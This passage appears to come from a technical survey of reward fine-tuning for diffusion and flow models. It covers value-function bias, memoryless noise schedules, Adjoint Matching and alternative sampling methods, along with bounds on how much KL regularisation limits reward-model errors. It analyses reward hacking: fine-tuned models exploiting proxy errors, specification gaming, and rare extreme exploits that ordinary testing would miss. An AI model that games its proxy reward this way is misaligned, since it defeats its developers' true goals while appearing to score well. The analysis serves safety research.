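Suppose X0 and X1 are single numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1 under the base model, and their correlation is c. The reward is r = aX1, and β = 1. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(aX1) moves its mean by a times its variance, so p* is normal with mean a and variance 1.

With the starting noise X0 fixed, the base model's X1 has mean cX0 and variance 1 − c². The tilt moves this conditional mean by only a(1 − c²), because the conditional variance is smaller. Averaging over X0 leaves the overall variance at 1 and gives a mean of a(1 − c²). At c = 0.8, the path penalty moves the mean by 0.36a, about a third of the correct amount.

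Uehara and colleagues show that the true optimum over paths also tilts the starting noise, giving it a density proportional to p0(X0) exp(−V(X0)/β). In this example, the tilt moves the mean of X0 from 0 to ac. This adds the missing ac² to the mean of X1, bringing the total to exactly a.

The correlation depends on the noise level. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) derives a general formula for it when the base model's samples are normally distributed. With variance 1 and a constant σ, the formula reduces to c² = exp(−πσ²/2), which gives the following results.

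| Noise level σ | Correlation c | Shift in the mean | KL(p‖p*) at a = 2 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.36a | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.79a | 0.09 |
| 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.97a | 0.002 |

All four samplers produce the same images from the base model, so a developer who compared them before fine-tuning would not see that each leads to a different fine-tuned model.

In this simple case, the bias is equivalent to a larger β. Moving the mean by δ produces a divergence of δ²/2 nats between final samples but a path KL of δ²/(2(1 − c²)) nats. At c = 0.8 the path KL is 2.8 times as large, so dividing β by 2.8 would correct the bias.

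With more than one dimension, the error can differ by direction. By the same formula, the base model's samples stay more strongly correlated with the starting noise in directions where they vary more. At σ = 1, the path penalty achieves 54% of the correct shift in a direction with variance 4 and 96% in a direction with variance 1/4. If the reward depends on both directions, no single β gives the correct shift in both.

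When the reward is curved, the path penalty can produce the wrong distribution even in one dimension. Dandapanthula and Boffi analyse the reward −(X1 − a)², which peaks at a. With β = 1 and base variance 1, the tilted distribution has its mean two-thirds of the way from 0 to a and a variance of 0.33. At c = 0.8, the path penalty moves the mean only 42% of the way and leaves a variance of 0.43. Lowering β to 0.36 corrects the mean, but the variance falls to 0.19, so the samples are too alike. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for normally distributed samples and this reward, any sampler that leaves some dependence between X0 and X1 misses both the correct mean and the correct variance.

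### Effect on reward exploitation

In the Gaussian example, the bias makes fine-tuning more cautious, so the fine-tuned model gives up some reward and is safer from the proxy's errors. The three-output example shows that the bias does not always have this effect, because its effect depends on which starting noises lead to which outputs.

Suppose that the ordinary answer, the good answer and the exploit are three kinds of image, and that only 1% of starting noises can lead to the exploit, each doing so a tenth of the time. At β = 0.5, p* produces the exploit 93% of the time and has a true reward of −4.6. The path-penalised optimum can't make those starting noises more common, so it produces the exploit at most 1% of the time and has a true reward of about 0.40. In this example, the method's failure to reach p* limits the harm from the error in the reward.

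Now suppose that 10% of starting noises always lead to the good image, and that the exploit comes evenly from all the others. At β = 1, the tilted distribution produces the exploit 11.2% of the time and has a true reward of −0.36. The path-penalised optimum produces it 12.8% of the time and has a true reward of −0.54. The tilted distribution moves probability toward the good image from everywhere else, including from the exploit. With X0 fixed, probability from noises that can't lead to the good image can move only toward the exploit.

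The path KL still bounds the KL divergence between the final samples from above. A guarantee that requires only a small KL divergence therefore applies to a model trained with the path penalty, but a guarantee about p* itself does not.

### Who had noticed

In February 2024, several months before *Adjoint Matching*, Uehara and colleagues pointed out that standard control algorithms fix the starting point, but reaching the tilted distribution requires learning the distribution of X0 as well. Their method first estimates the value function by sampling from the base model and predicting the reward from the starting noise. It then trains a second diffusion process to produce the tilted starting noise, and finally fine-tunes the original model starting from that noise. *Fine-tuning of diffusion models via stochastic control* (2024) treats the approach rigorously and extends it to other divergences.

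One experiment tested the method on generating eight-letter DNA sequences, whose true reward, a measured binding strength, was known. Without a KL penalty, the proxy reward reached 1.0 and the true reward 0.76. The method reached 0.99 and 0.88, while a conventional KL-penalised reinforcement-learning baseline reached 0.99 and 0.84. These results show that a penalty helps, but they are weaker evidence about the starting noise, because the two penalised methods also used different optimisation algorithms.

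Domingo-Enrich and colleagues objected that learning the starting noise only shifts the work elsewhere, since it requires a second generative model. In their account of the field in 2024, most methods for fine-tuning diffusion models largely ignored the base model and maximised the reward. A few, including DPOK, added a penalty that encouraged samples to stay near the base model, but nobody had worked out how the resulting distribution related to p*, and no simple method provably produced the tilted distribution. Their solution keeps the path penalty and chooses a noise schedule that makes X1 independent of X0. They fine-tuned a one-dimensional flow model at constant noise levels and obtained visibly wrong distributions, as the theory predicts.

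Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' criticism applies less to DPOK than it first appears. DPOK bases its analysis on DDPM, an older diffusion sampler that adds noise at every step. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues themselves classify DDPM as already making X1 independent of X0 when the steps are small. The bias matters most for samplers with little or no noise, which have since become more common.

The bias is also easy to overlook in the mathematics. Optimising over all possible distributions of paths gives the correct tilt, including the tilted starting noise. Lu's lecture notes derive this result, then present adjusting only the sampler's steps as an equivalent problem. The two are equivalent only if Z(X0) is the same for every starting noise.

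Two years after *Adjoint Matching*, the velocity penalty is still in common use. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, object that it constrains the sampling dynamics and only indirectly the output distribution. It can penalise a model whose output distribution has not changed. In the Gaussian example with c = 0.8, suppose that fine-tuning only makes each starting noise X0 lead to the samples that −X0 led to before. The distribution of X1 is unchanged, so the KL divergence between final samples is zero, but the path KL is at least 3.6 nats.

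Passaro and colleagues add that many recent methods don't compute the path KL either. To train faster, these methods mix finished images with fresh noise instead of using the sampler's own paths. They then compare the two models' velocities on the mixtures, with weights over t chosen by rule of thumb. This further weakens the link between the penalty and the divergence between final samples.

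## Methods that provably reach the tilted distribution

The value function bias exists because some starting noises lead to better images than others, and fine-tuning with a path penalty can't make those noises more common. The bias would disappear if every starting noise led to the same distribution of images. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues showed that a developer can achieve this by choosing how much noise the sampler adds during fine-tuning.

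### The memoryless noise schedule

A sampler is memoryless if X0 and X1 are independent under the base model. The normaliser Z(X0) is then the same for every X0, and the value function is constant too. The bias factor is therefore a constant, which normalisation cancels, so the final samples follow p*. In the Gaussian example, this is the case c = 0, where the mean moves by the full amount a.

The schedule that achieves this depends on how pre-training mixed images with noise. Write the mixture as X_t = γ_t X0 + α_t X1, where γ_t falls from 1 to 0 and α_t rises from 0 to 1. The memoryless noise schedule is

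σ(t)² = 2η_t, where η_t = γ_t (γ_t α_t′/α_t − γ_t′)

and the primes are time derivatives. For the simple flow-matching mixture, α_t = t and γ_t = 1 − t, so η_t = (1 − t)/t. The noise level is infinite at t = 0 and falls to zero at t = 1. The sampler scrambles the starting noise completely before any of the image has formed, then leaves the nearly finished image alone.

Beyler and Bach (2026), in *Weighted Adjoint Matching*, explain the formula by running generation backwards. The backward process gradually adds fresh noise to a real image until nothing of the image is left, so the final noise is independent of the original image. At σ² = 2η_t, the sampler exactly reverses this process, reproducing the joint distribution of whole paths as well as the distribution of arrays at each time. X0 and X1 are therefore independent in the sampler too.

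Other schedules are also memoryless. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that σ(t)² = 2η_t + χ(t) qualifies exactly when

α_s exp(−∫ₛᵗ χ(q) / (2γ_q²) dq) → 0 as s → 0

for every later time t. Extra noise always meets this condition, because α_s tends to zero by itself. For the simple mixture, multiplying 2η_t by any positive constant also works, since all that matters is that σ² grows like 1/t near the start. A constant σ fails.

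However, the developer can change the noise level after fine-tuning only if fine-tuning uses σ² = 2η_t. Developers need this flexibility because most deployed image generators run with no added noise. Let G_t(x) be the log of the base model's average of exp(r(X1)/β) over the images it can still reach from array x at time t. The optimal fine-tuned sampler adds σ²∇G_t to the base sampler's drift, which is the non-random part of each step, and changes the score at time t from s to s + ∇G_t. But the drift of any sampler in this family contains the score multiplied by σ²/2 + η_t, so a network that represents the new score would add (σ²/2 + η_t)∇G_t. The two additions are equal only if σ² = 2η_t.

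With that schedule, fine-tuning produces the same network that pre-training on samples from p* would have, and the network works at any noise level. Beltran-Velez and colleagues point out that a model fine-tuned with any other schedule works only with the schedule used in training.

### Adjoint Matching

With this schedule, the path penalty has the right optimum. Adjoint Matching finds it by repeating three steps, given here for the simple mixture.

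1. The current model generates a batch of paths with memoryless noise: X_{t+h} = X_t + h [2v(X_t, t) − X_t/t] + σ(t) √h ε.
2. The program computes the reward gradient at each final image, sets ã₁ = −∇r(X1)/β, and carries this vector back along the path: ã_{t−h} = ã_t + h [∇(2v0(X_t, t) − X_t/t)]ᵀ ã_t.
3. The optimiser adjusts the network so that its velocity at each point on the path moves toward v0(X_t, t) − η_t ã_t, minimising a weighted squared error. It treats the path and the vectors ã_t as fixed data.

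The lean adjoint, ã_t, is a vector that describes how a small change to the array at time t would affect the final reward if the base model's drift carried the change forward. Its sign is reversed, so subtracting it steers the path toward higher reward. The standard adjoint method also tracks how the change would affect later corrections and their penalties. The lean adjoint omits these extra terms, which average to zero at the optimum. This saves computation and can reduce noise in the updates. The update is no longer the gradient of the penalised objective, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimum is still the only stationary point of the expected loss.

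The Gaussian example, with reward aX1 and β = 1, can be worked by hand. The lean adjoint is −at/((1 − t)² + t²) on every path, so the regression target is

v0(x, t) + a(1 − t) / ((1 − t)² + t²)

This is exactly the velocity of a flow model for p*, which has mean a and variance 1. A single round reaches the target because the reward gradient is the same everywhere. With a neural reward model, the gradient differs from image to image, and the paths must be resampled as the model changes.

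The factor t/((1 − t)² + t²) is never more than about 1.2 and vanishes at the noisy end. In *A unified perspective on fine-tuning and sampling with diffusion and flow models*, Domingo-Enrich, Du and Albergo (2026) prove that it bounds the growth of the lean adjoint whenever the base distribution is strongly log-concave, meaning that it has a single peak at least as sharp as a normal distribution's. For real models, they argue that although image distributions have many peaks, paths spend most of their time near one peak or another, where the condition holds locally. They also prove that the method's gradient has finite variance, unlike those of two common alternatives based on score matching.

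### The image experiments

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues fine-tuned a text-to-image flow model on 40,000 prompts, using the ImageReward model as the proxy. They then generated images for 1,000 new prompts and scored them on match to the prompt (ClipScore and PickScore), preference (HPSv2, a model not used in training), and diversity among images for the same prompt. The table gives results for sampling without noise.

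| Method | ClipScore | PickScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 18.2 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| DPO | 27.8 | 17.9 | 17.3 | 54.1 |
| ReFL | 30.1 | 19.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT-1 | 31.0 | 19.4 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| Discrete adjoint, β = 0.00008 | 29.3 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 53.4 |
| Continuous adjoint, β = 0.00008 | 29.5 | 19.0 | 21.3 | 48.4 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 31.4 | 19.6 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
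| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 31.7 | 19.8 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

ReFL and DRaFT-1 follow the reward gradient through one step of the sampler, have no KL penalty and depend on early stopping. Adjoint Matching at the smaller β scored as well as DRaFT-1 on HPSv2 and kept considerably more diversity. It also beat the two ordinary adjoint methods on every score except diversity, with about the same training time.

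These results show a better trade-off between reward and diversity, but they don't show that the model reached p*. The two ordinary adjoint methods and Adjoint Matching at β = 0.00008 share an objective and therefore a target. Their HPSv2 scores range from 19.7 to 24.5, so at most one of them can have reached that target. Even at β = 0.001, small differences in ImageReward change an image's relative odds enormously. A model at that target would produce almost only top-scoring images, which is hard to reconcile with a diversity score three-quarters of the base model's. The penalty probably acted together with limited training time, much as early stopping does for DRaFT-1.

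### What the proof assumes

The guarantee assumes a perfect base model, infinitely small sampling steps, a differentiable reward and optimisation that reaches the stationary point. The uniqueness result applies to the correction as an arbitrary function of x and t, so it does not rule out poor stationary points in the parameters of a particular network.

The assumptions about the base model and the step size appear to fail noticeably. In theory, the base model's images have the same distribution at any noise level, but in the experiments its ClipScore was 28.3 without noise and 24.2 with the memoryless schedule. Even a method that tilted the memoryless sampler's distribution perfectly would therefore start from a worse set of images than the deployed model produces. The implementation also shifts σ(t) slightly to avoid dividing by zero at t = 0. Developers often apply classifier-free guidance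 afterwards, which extrapolates from an unprompted model's velocity past the prompted model's. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows in general which distribution a guided model samples from.

The large early noise also slows training. In *Improved Techniques for Fine-Tuning Flow Models via Adjoint Matching*, Guo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) accept that the exact tilt requires the memoryless schedule, but they give up that guarantee and train without noise to converge faster. On SiT-XL/2, an image generator with 675 million parameters, training on all 50 steps raised the HPSv2 reward from 0.183 to 0.279 with noise and to 0.290 without it. Training on only the last 10 steps gave 0.319 with noise and 0.316 without, in a little over half the time per update. Skipping the early steps therefore helped more than removing the noise. However, skipping them also gives up the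 exact tilt, because the optimal correction is generally non-zero at every time. Beyler and Bach add that it does not keep the model's early behaviour fixed, since the same network is used at every step.

Beyler and Bach question whether developers should want the exact tilt. Suppose the base model produces two clusters of images equally often, and the reward favours images near the centre line of either cluster. The tilt narrows both clusters, but it also moves probability to the one that was already narrower, however far apart they are. With variances of 0.25 and 4 across the line, reward −x²/2 and β = 0.1, the narrow cluster's share rises from 50% to 77%. A developer who wanted brighter pictures of every digit could end up with more pictures of whichever digit is already brightest. Beyler and Bach propose a heavier penalty early in the path, when the sampler settles the coarse features.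 In experiments on Gaussian mixtures and handwritten digits, this gave a better trade-off between reward and balance, but it targets a different distribution from p*.

### Tilting the starting noise

One way to remove the bias is to make the starting noise irrelevant. Uehara and colleagues instead learn the tilted distribution of the starting noise. Their approach works with an ordinary noise schedule, but an error in the value function or in the second generative model carries over to the final images.

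When sampling adds no noise, the whole tilt can take place in the starting noise. Let g be a frozen generator that turns noise z into an image g(z). Shin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models*, use the distribution

q*(z) ∝ N(z) exp(r(g(z))/β)

where N is the standard normal density. Every noise that leads to a given image gets the same factor, exp(r/β), so the image's total probability changes by that factor too and the outputs follow p* exactly. This is the noiseless case, in which the path penalty fails completely.

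Shin and colleagues train a small flow model to produce q*. The reward can be a black box with no gradient, such as image compressibility. Although the identity is exact, the training is approximate because it estimates likelihoods with a heuristic and replaces the KL penalty with a squared difference between velocities. On two image generators that need only one to four steps, the trained noise model scored about as well as methods that search for good noise separately for each image, while using between 1/16 and 1/200 of the computation per image.

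### Matching a constant

Another family of methods uses a property of the tilted distribution over paths. If p is that distribution, then

log p0(path) + r(X1)/β − log p(path) = log Z

on every path. Trajectory-balance losses penalise the squared difference between the left side and a learned constant. The version for fine-tuning is called relative trajectory balance, because it measures the new model relative to a base model. The loss is zero only when p is the tilted path distribution. It needs no reward gradient, and the paths can come from any sampler that covers the possibilities, including an older copy of the model.

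The loss does not remove the value function bias by itself. If the starting noise keeps its original distribution, the left side can be constant only when Z(X0) is the same for every X0, so the method still needs a memoryless schedule or a learned starting distribution. Giving each starting noise its own constant would let the loss reach zero, but the optimum would then have the value function bias.

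Ou, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL*, minimise the variance of the left side, which is equivalent to fitting the constant. They prove that when the paths come from the current model, the gradient equals that of the ordinary KL-penalised objective. The practical advantage therefore comes from using other paths and estimating the constant well. They apply the loss to one sampling step at a time and assign rewards to unfinished images, so the steps combine into p* only if those rewards correctly predict the final one. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their best variant raised the HPSv2 reward from 0.237 to 0.282, while GRPO reached 0.268. Diversity fell from 0.44 to 0.29, and they report that both methods were prone to reward hacking.

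### Rejection, small steps and weighted samples

The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which draws an image from the base model and keeps it with probability exp((r(x) − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper bound on the reward. The kept images are exact samples from p*, and the method doesn't require computing the density of a finished image. In *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, Anil, Ul Haque and colleagues (2025) build on this by training the model on the kept images in the ordinary way.

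The method wastes almost all its samples, keeping about 0.9% at β = 1 and 0.1% at β = 0.5 in the three-output example. Developers usually generate M images and keep the best few instead. Anil and colleagues show that the result is still an exact tilt, but for a reshaped reward. When only the best of M is kept, the tilt is F(r(x))^(M−1), where F(r) is the fraction of base samples that score below r. An enormous proxy score then has no more effect than any other score that ranks first, and no image becomes more than M times as likely as under the base model.

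They also apply the selection to half-finished images, train the model only on the steps up to that point, and let the base model finish. Half-finished images are noisier, which makes them easier to model but worse predictors of the reward. In a molecule experiment, the variance in reward that the noisy array left unexplained was 0.134 at the start, 0.131 halfway through and 0.085 after three-quarters of the steps. The final distribution is a smoothed version of p*, in which an image gains probability if its half-finished form tends to lead to high rewards.

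Iterative tilting avoids both reward gradients and heavy rejection by dividing the tilt into N small ones. Pachebat, Conforti and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Tilting for Diffusion Fine-Tuning*, show that each small tilt changes the score by 1/(Nβ) times a covariance between the reward and the noising process, which they estimate from samples. The approximation error per tilt is proportional to 1/N², so if these errors add up, the total shrinks like 1/N. Training errors can also accumulate, because each stage trains its network on the previous stage's output. The only test so far is on a two-dimensional Gaussian mixture with a linear reward.

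Sequential Monte Carlo, described earlier as a way to estimate Z, can also correct samples at inference without changing the model, because its weighted samples approximate p*. Mattar and Freedman (2026), in *Composing and Steering Diffusion Models with Generalized Feynman-Kac Correctors*, extend this technique to combinations of several models and closely match the known answers on Gaussian problems. The weighted averages are exact only as the number of samples goes to infinity. *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) proves that, with a fixed number of candidates, a strong enough tilt fills the whole batch with copies of the best one. At that β, p* could still contain many different images, including some that were never among the candidates.

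### When sampling from the tilt is intractable

None of these guarantees limits the running time, and for some combinations of base model and reward no fast method is likely to exist. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (2024) builds an example from a function f that is easy to compute but hard to invert. It is easy to generate s and f(s) together by drawing s at random and computing f(s). Conditioning on a given value of f(s), which is a form of tilting, requires inverting f. The construction hides f(s) so that a small network can still represent the base model's scores, which means the difficulty comes from the tilt rather than the base model.

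Sampling from the tilted distribution can be hard even when the reward is very simple. *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) shows this using the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers w₁, …, w_d splits into two groups with equal sums. The base model assigns each number to a group by a fair coin flip, x_i = +1 or −1. The reward is −(d + 5)(w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d)², which is zero for an equal split and at most −(d + 5) for any other. If an equal split exists, p* at β = 1 produces one more than 99% of the time. A fast sampler for p* would therefore solve the partition problem quickly, and with it every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible. The difficulty comes from combining this reward with this base model, since the two-cluster example also had a negative squared reward and its tilt has a closed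 form.

The theorem rules out a fast general method, whether it fine-tunes the model or corrects samples at inference. On some problems, therefore, Adjoint Matching must either take impractically long to optimise or use a network that cannot represent the answer. The theorem does not imply that an image generator paired with a preference model is such a problem. It leaves open whether a small network could sample from p*, but rules out a fast procedure that finds one in every case. It also does not exclude an algorithm whose running time grows with the size of the numbers in the problem, which are exponentially large in the hard cases.

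Some tilts are provably easy. For a linear reward g·x with β = 1, Moitra and colleagues give the tilted model's score in terms of the base model's. In the notation used above it is

s*(x, t) = g/α_t + s(x + (γ_t²/α_t) g, t)

A developer can thus sample from p* without any training, by shifting the base network's input and adding a constant vector to its output. Rewards that increase with the square of a few linear features are also tractable, because their exponentials are mixtures of linear tilts. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends this to any sufficiently smooth convex reward that depends on a few features, with a running time exponential in the number of features.

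They also show that the hardness depends on using KL to measure closeness. A Wasserstein penalty grows with how far each sample moves, so its optimum shifts samples toward nearby points with higher reward instead of changing how often each one appears. With a squared-distance penalty, sampling becomes tractable for concave rewards, including the kind that is intractable under KL, although the resulting distribution is no longer p*. Both papers assume the base model's scores are exact. How score errors affect tilted sampling is still largely an open question.

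## What a small KL divergence guarantees about reward errors

If training reaches p*, whether p* is safe depends on the proxy's errors. The proxy reward equals the true reward plus an error, r(x) = u(x) + δ(x). Limiting the KL divergence bounds how far the average error can rise, but that bound can be very loose if the proxy reward is far too high for outputs that the base model hardly ever produces.

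### How far the average error can rise

The limit follows from a change-of-measure inequality, which uses an average under the base model to bound an average under any other model. The earlier identity J(p) = β log Z − β KL(p‖p*) implies that J is never more than β log Z. With any function h of the output as the reward, and β = 1, this rearranges to

E_p[h] ≤ KL(p‖p0) + log E_p0[exp(h)]

Assume that the error is sub-Gaussian with scale σ under the base model, which means roughly that its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. (In this section, σ has nothing to do with a sampler's noise level.) The exact condition is that log E_p0[exp(λ(δ − δ̄))] ≤ λ²σ²/2 for every number λ, where δ̄ is the base model's average error. Setting h = λ(δ − δ̄) for a positive λ and dividing by λ gives

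E_p[δ] − δ̄ ≤ KL(p‖p0)/λ + λσ²/2

The right side is smallest at λ = √(2KL)/σ, where the inequality becomes

E_p[δ] − δ̄ ≤ σ √(2 KL(p‖p0))

At 2 nats, for example, the average error can rise by at most 2σ, and at 8 nats by at most 4σ. The bound holds for every model p, however the developer trained it.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves this inequality for the reward itself, which limits how much any algorithm can increase the reward at a given divergence. For somewhat heavier tails, the limit rises to σ√(2KL) + c KL, where c is a constant that depends on the tail. Mroueh treats heavier tails as an opportunity, since fine-tuning can gain more when the base model has more exceptional outputs, but when the same formula is applied to the error, heavier tails leave more room for exploitation.

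### When the true reward must rise

The gain in true reward is the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in the average error. True reward must therefore increase if the proxy gain exceeds σ√(2KL). A developer can measure the proxy gain and the divergence, which leaves only σ unknown. If the proxy reward rises by 2 at a divergence of 5 nats, the guarantee requires σ to be below 0.63.

At p*, the proxy gain has an exact formula. By definition, log(p*/p0) = r/β − log Z. Averaging this over p* gives KL(p*‖p0) = E_p*[r]/β − log Z, and averaging it over p0 gives −KL(p0‖p*) = E_p0[r]/β − log Z. Subtracting the two removes log Z:

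E_p*[r] − E_p0[r] = β [KL(p*‖p0) + KL(p0‖p*)]

The true reward must therefore rise whenever

β [KL(p*‖p0) + KL(p0‖p*)] > σ √(2 KL(p*‖p0))

If r is normally distributed under the base model with standard deviation s, both divergences equal s²/(2β²) and the condition reduces to s > σ. A proxy whose scores vary more than its errors is then safe to optimise at any β. This is the best possible condition in terms of s and σ alone, because if the error is always σ/s times the proxy reward, the true reward is (1 − σ/s) times the proxy reward, and optimising the proxy lowers it whenever σ > s.

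Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study a related case in which u and δ are jointly normal and may be correlated. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They model optimisation as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold m. For large m, the average true reward of those outputs is about

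m (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of u, b is the variance of δ, and c is their covariance. If a is larger than b, then a + c is positive whatever the correlation, so the true reward keeps rising. The exponential tilt divides the gain between u and δ in the same proportion. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign because the correlation between r and u among the selected outputs goes to zero, yet u still improves.

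The three-output example is much less favourable. The error is 10 for the exploit and zero otherwise, and its standard deviation under the base model is only 0.32, slightly less than the proxy's 0.34. But the smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is 2.7, because the condition must also cover the rare large error. The table compares the resulting bound with what happens at p*.

| β | Gain in proxy reward | Largest rise in error the bound allows | Actual rise in error | Change in true reward |
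|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.04 | +0.01 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −0.45 |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 9.5 | 9.3 | −4.7 |

The bound holds in every row, but it never guarantees an improvement, even at β = 3, where one occurs. At β = 0.5, the bound is almost exact.

Every bounded error is sub-Gaussian, with σ at most half its range, so the assumption is easy to satisfy. Finding a small σ is harder, because σ depends on outputs that a developer is unlikely to sample. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats the general problem using an error envelope, a function that limits the proxy's overestimate at each distance from the base model. Bounded rewards always have such an envelope, but it may be too loose to help, and validating a useful one for a real evaluator is a separate empirical problem.

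### Rare bad events

Sometimes the concern is a particular kind of output, such as working malicious code, and not the average error. Let q be the probability of such an output under the base model and P its probability after fine-tuning. In the change-of-measure inequality, set h to log(1/q) for these outputs and to zero for all others. The base model's average of exp(h) is then (1 − q) + q(1/q), which is less than 2, so

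P log(1/q) ≤ KL(p‖p0) + log 2

and

P ≤ (KL(p‖p0) + log 2) / log(1/q)

If an event has a base probability of one in a million, a divergence of 5 nats allows P to be as high as 41%. This limit is nearly exact, since a model can reach 41.1% by making the bad outputs more common and leaving everything else in proportion. If the proxy gives all the bad outputs one score and all other outputs a lower one, p* at a suitable β is that model. The budgets of 6 and 10 nats that Ziegler's team used would allow 48% and 77%.

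The log 2 term makes the formula loose at very small divergences. At 0.01 nats, the formula allows a probability of up to 5%, while solving the underlying inequality exactly gives a limit of about 0.16%, which is still 1,600 times the base probability.

KL gives weak protection here because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. Making an event 400,000 times as likely adds only about 13 to that logarithm, and only on the fraction of outputs where the event occurs. If the density ratio itself is capped, so that no output can become more than e⁵ (about 148) times as likely, the divergence is also at most 5 nats, but a one-in-a-million event can reach a probability of only 0.015%.

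| Base probability of the event | Limit from a KL divergence of 5 nats | Limit from a density-ratio cap of e⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 82% | 15% |
| 1 in a million | 41% | 0.015% |
| 1 in a billion | 27% | 0.000015% |

If the event becomes a thousand times rarer in the base model, its worst-case probability falls by the same factor under the cap, but only from 41% to 27% under the KL limit.

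### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method with such a cap in a paper for a 2016 workshop. A quantilizer ranks the base distribution's outputs by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction. Choosing from the top 1/C makes no output more than C times as likely. The cap gives a guarantee about any cost that is never negative:

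E_p[cost] = E_p0[(p/p0) × cost] ≤ C E_p0[cost]

As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the result, choosing from the top tenth has at most ten times the average cost of sampling from the base distribution. Taylor also proved that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that limit cost in this way. The developer doesn't need to know what the cost is, only that sampling from the base distribution rarely incurs it.

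In the three-output example, the top tenth contains the exploit and nearly all the good answers. A quantilizer therefore gives the good answer 99% of the time and the exploit 1% of the time, so its average true reward is 0.94. At the same divergence from the base model, 2.3 nats, p* produces the exploit 42% of the time and has an average true reward of −1.9. The quantilizer uses only the ranking, so it would behave the same if the exploit scored 1.1 instead of 5.

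Best-of-n sampling, which keeps the best of n outputs, caps the density ratio at n, as it did for images. Mroueh proves that the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling is at most log n − (n − 1)/n under fairly general conditions, which is about 4 nats for n = 148. The tilted distribution caps the density ratio at exp(r_max/β)/Z, where r_max is the highest reward. This cap is low only if β is not too small compared with the spread of rewards.

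*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines when the quantilizer's guarantee applies. The guarantee covers reward errors only if the proxy never underrates an output, or if there is a known limit on how much it can do so. Without that limit, large negative errors could cancel large positive ones in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer could select only outputs with positive errors. Carey proves that, in this case, no strategy except imitating the base distribution has a guarantee.

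Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In Hopper, a game with a hopping robot, the proxy rewarded leaning forward, while the true reward was for staying upright and moving ahead. In all three games, the quantilizers achieved higher true reward than reinforcement learning on the proxy. Compared with plain imitation, choosing from the top 1% was clearly better in Hopper, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games, including Video Pinball, where the theory applies best. A network trained on selected demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer, so it may exceed the cap.

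MIRI also notes that the method depends heavily on the choice of base distribution and works poorly in repeated games, where caps can multiply. A cap of 10 on each of six successive decisions allows a particular sequence to become a million times as likely as under the base distribution. For a language model, the cap must apply to whole texts, because a cap on each token allows almost anything over a long answer.

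### Heavy-tailed errors

The sub-Gaussian bound becomes weaker as the error's tail becomes heavier, and eventually there is no bound. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, locate the point at which this happens. Let F(t) be the probability that a quantity exceeds t. They call its distribution heavy-tailed if

exp(at) F(t) → ∞ as t → ∞, for every a > 0

A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Power laws, such as F(t) = 1/t², and log-normal distributions have heavy tails. Normal and exponential distributions have light tails.

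Their Theorem 1 concerns any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. It states that another distribution exists with a mean as large as one likes and a KL divergence from the original as small as one likes. To construct it, choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of values above t to k/t, where k is the desired increase in the mean. Each of these values exceeds t, so together they contribute at least k. The divergence is at most about

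(k/t) log(1/F(t))

For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the required KL divergence goes to zero as t rises. For an exponential tail, log(1/F(t)) is proportional to t, so the required divergence stays proportional to k and raising the threshold t does not reduce it.

Suppose an error of size 10,000 has a base probability of 10⁻⁸. Raising this probability to 10⁻³ adds 10 to the mean reward and produces a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats. Under the same power law, an error of a million would have a base probability of 10⁻¹². Raising that to 10⁻⁵ also adds 10 to the mean reward, but with a KL divergence of only about 0.00015 nats. The fine-tuned model then behaves like the base model 99,999 times in 100,000. Ordinary testing would probably find nothing wrong with it, and its average proxy reward would look excellent.

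Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. The reward depends only on the finished text, so a model can make every text above the threshold more likely by the same factor. This preserves the relative probabilities of texts with the same reward, so the divergence between the models equals the divergence between their reward distributions. Theorem 2 shows that when the reward has a light tail, a bounded divergence implies a bounded mean reward, and the change in the mean goes to zero with the divergence. If the true reward has a light tail but the error makes the proxy's tail heavy, some models have arbitrarily high proxy reward, a negligible divergence from the base model, and a true reward no higher than the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

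When r has a heavy upper tail, the normaliser Z is infinite at every β, so p* does not exist. J has no maximum either, because for any model, some other model with a rarer and more extreme error has a higher J.

### Why the positive result needs independence

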